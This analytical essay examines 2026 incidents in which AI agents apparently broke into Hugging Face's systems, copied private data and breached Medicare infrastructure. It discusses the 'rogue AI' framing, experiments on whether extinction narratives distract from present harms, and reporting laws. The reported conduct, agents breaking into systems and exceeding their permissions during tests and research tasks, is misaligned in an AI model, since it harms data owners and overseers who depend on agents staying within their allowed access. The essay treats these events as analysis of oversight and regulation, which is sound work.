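The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Nobody in this chain wanted a break-in, and the agents gained nothing from it, since most already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. The remedies, which make a duller story, are monitoring every test, rewarding agents for stopping, and deciding in advance who must act on a warning and who can halt a run. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance expert at the University of Sydney, took a similar view in Scimex (2026), saying that the headline was "rogue AI" but the real story was economics, geopolitics and governance.

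Removing either villain would probably not have ended the harm. A second OpenAI model copied some of Hugging Face's private data, and agents from other companies broke into other systems. Changing the conditions made more difference. When a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in a later test, attempts to break into infrastructure fell, and the largest drop was more than 100-fold. But OpenAI ran that test itself and had also chosen the original conditions, so the third version does not clear the company.

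The remedies would also have different effects on an agentless failure, such as the drifting forecast of hospital beds near Perth.

| Cause of the break-in | Main remedy | Use against a drifting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Disobedient machine | retrain or contain it | none, because the forecast breaks no rules |
| Reckless company | punish it and make it disclose incidents | some, if somebody can show that the company was careless |
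| Permissions and incentives | monitor systems in use and decide who must act on warnings | a good deal, if the rules cover ordinary models |

### Why critics object to the rogue story

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts drew a lot of attention, and several writers objected to the story in them.

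The science writer Philip Ball argued in October, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry had imposed this story on everyone else. He wrote that the industry could draw on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and on the assumption that a technology's builders know best what it will do. Ball therefore wants critics to dispute the framing instead of arguing about the probability of extinction. His argument helps to explain why the story spreads, but the story could suit the industry and still be true. Coxon was also accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives, which does not flatter them.

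Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, called superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on blame until it disappears. In her view, the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, likewise argued that it is convenient for companies when their models are said to "escape" and "hallucinate" instead of malfunction. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a shell game in which designers, deployers, clients and users can each say that responsibility is still unclear. The tractor driver in *The Grapes of Wrath*, at the bottom of a similar chain, could not say who was responsible for the evictions.

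Houser's version also has a villain, OpenAI. She compares the Hugging Face incident to firing a weapon and wants to ask OpenAI why it aimed the weapon, turned off the safety lock and pulled the trigger. OpenAI did run the test with weaker safeguards, but it did not aim at Hugging Face. Her comparison attributes the intention to the company instead of the machine, although neither OpenAI nor its staff seems to have wanted the attack.

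The same two ways of rejecting the rogue story appear in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. One expert said the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms that accumulate. Another said the pressing risk was "evil corporations", not evil AI. Only the first answer can include drift or correlated error.

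Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, is more concerned about remedies. He accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but thinks apocalyptic scenarios are a useful distraction for people who oppose proven ways of regulating technology. He argues that many present harms come from overrating AI. He reports that the American military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He also reports that an insurer allegedly used a very inaccurate model to deny claims. Stories about unstoppable machines could make such overconfidence worse. If nobody meant to hit a school, the bombing is close to an agentless failure, but the insurance case already has a culprit in the insurer.

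This dispute is older than the incidents. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and the philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar*. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said doomsday stories do so well partly because books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories that are easy to talk about. The expert added that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

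*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into two claims. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and a bigger role for technology executives. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Both claims are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused both the hype and the fear, and many people who warn of extinction also worry about present harms, which strengthens the case for oversight now.

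### What the scare put on the agenda

David Futrelle, writing in *The Nation*, thinks the danger from rogue AI is real. He compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, since seeing one suggests there are more, and he advises fear and aggressive regulation. He cites Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and felt that it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. If that is even roughly right, attention to rogue agents is not wasted, whatever its effect on attention to other subjects. The critics' case was easier to make when the danger was hypothetical.

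The cockroach argument also suggests that one dramatic failure could expose others. OpenAI identified the Medicare breach through a review of billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, about three weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident. But the review looked for misbehaving agents, so it would not have found a hospital's drifting forecast.

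The Medicare case shows how quickly such a story can reach a government once staff notice it. OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tip-offs on 10 September, and staff first saw the message the following day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The incident then led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, so the agent's actions and OpenAI's delay did more to prompt the response than any known damage.

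The agent's task was ordinary research into medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. Investigators could examine permissions, monitoring and late notification, which also matter in mundane failures.

American politicians also reacted. PBS reported that the rogue agents were fuelling calls for regulation. Even Houser called it good news that more lawmakers were discussing the subject seriously, although the bipartisan bill she mentioned had stalled.

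Cotra drew a systemic lesson from the Hugging Face case. Her team had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). She concluded that "we're not going to get out of this trap" without agreed rules enforced uniformly and fairly, which the fish farmers on Scott Alexander's polluted lake also need. So at least one person who studied a rogue swarm closely described a coordination failure.

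### Experiments on readers

The best test of the distraction argument so far is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. Most participants were American, and half of those in the second experiment were British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

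Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the third experiment, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

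In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which may be a sign of distraction. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and if none of them were true, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have arisen by chance.

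So a few headlines about extinction do not seem to make readers care less about bias or jobs. This finding settles less of the dispute than the paper's title suggests. Readers can rate every danger highly, since raising one rating doesn't require lowering another, but an editor with room for ten AI stories who gives six to rogue agents has only four left for everything else. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

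Ahmed and others argue that describing AI in human terms excuses companies. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such language on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles explained either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, and each set had two versions. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

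Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times as likely the results would be under one hypothesis as under another. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured "no effect" of human-like wording for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. The outcomes included how participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system itself by responsibility for a harm. Human-like wording did not noticeably produce the shift in responsibility from the company to the machine that the critics would expect.

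But the articles were neutral explanations and contained no story about a machine that had done something wrong. A fifth group of 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more afraid of losing control over AI. They seem to have held developers about as responsible as before, which also counts against the idea that alarming texts lead readers to excuse companies.

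The result on safety testing is less secure than the one on society, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. It could still matter for agentless failures, because a hospital would discover drift through testing, and readers who lose faith in testing might stop supporting it. They might equally demand better tests. The warnings also seem to have led participants to describe a chatbot in more human terms themselves. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.671 is slightly smaller than another that they call weak.

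Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would get people to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

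The people behind this study have an interest in persuasion. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and a third author works for Blue State, a campaign agency. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* confirms that the centre, a think tank, wrote the paper with both organisations. But they want governments to reduce catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to make messages about extinction look weak.

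Forced choices show which message people prefer, but one message has to rank last even if they all work, and participants didn't have to sign anything. The weak results for inequality and mental health suggest that a message isn't compelling just because the harm it describes is already happening. Trippenbach and colleagues think the successful themes were concrete. People in their focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. A campaign about drift could try the same approach by following one patient waiting for a bed.

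All three experiments took place before July 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public, but less than a year later Coxon's resignation put the subject at the centre of American politics. How people react to a message about a hypothetical danger is probably a poor guide to how they respond when a company admits that something like it has happened. The experiments also didn't cover drift or correlated error. Bias and job losses are familiar subjects with recognisable victims, so people could stay concerned about them despite many rogue-AI stories, while less familiar failures go unnoticed.

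### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

Distraction could also work through institutions without changing anyone's opinions. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review research and read Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treat its effect on the news agenda, funding and regulators as an open question.

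Claims about how rogue-AI stories affect news coverage of agentless failures have little evidence behind them. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains that tales of rogue agents dominated technology news in the summer of 2026, when the main story should probably have been the AI companies' uncertain finances, but he gives no count of the coverage. Even if he is right, the neglected story was about finances, and drift might have received no more coverage in a quieter summer. To find out, researchers could compare the number of reports on ordinary AI failures in the weeks before and after each rogue-agent disclosure, and check whether outlets that covered the rogue agents heavily cut those reports more than other outlets did.

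It is just as unclear whether fear of rogue AI takes funding away from research on present failures. Houser points out that think tanks concerned with a hostile superintelligence have received many millions from Silicon Valley, but donors who fear extinction might otherwise have spent that money on something unrelated to AI.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It lists these issues as cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Nearly all of them involve a deliberate wrongdoer, so a legislature can avoid being distracted by rogue-AI stories and still overlook failures that nobody intended.

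The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, offer better evidence. AEI, an American think tank, noted soon after the Hugging Face break-in that none of these laws would have required OpenAI to report it. California's law makes loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or injury. It has another category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls, which might apply to some of what OpenAI disclosed later. But legislators wrote these laws with catastrophes in mind, and the laws did not cover a real rogue incident because it did too little damage. They would not cover drift in a hospital's forecast either, since they apply only to developers of very large models.

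Either a system's actions or the resulting harm can trigger a reporting rule. If Australia's planned law requires companies to report AI agents that exceed their permissions, it will cover another Medicare breach but not models that drift. A requirement to report serious harm, whatever the cause, could cover both if someone notices the harm.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest towards covering dull failures. It requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or sorting emergency patients, to collect data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetimes, which is a direct way to look for drift. The European Commission proposed this duty in 2021 as part of a law modelled on product safety rules. That was five years before the rogue-agent incidents, so stories about those agents did not prompt it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed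 postponing the requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

Even this duty does little about correlated error, because each company has to monitor only its own system.
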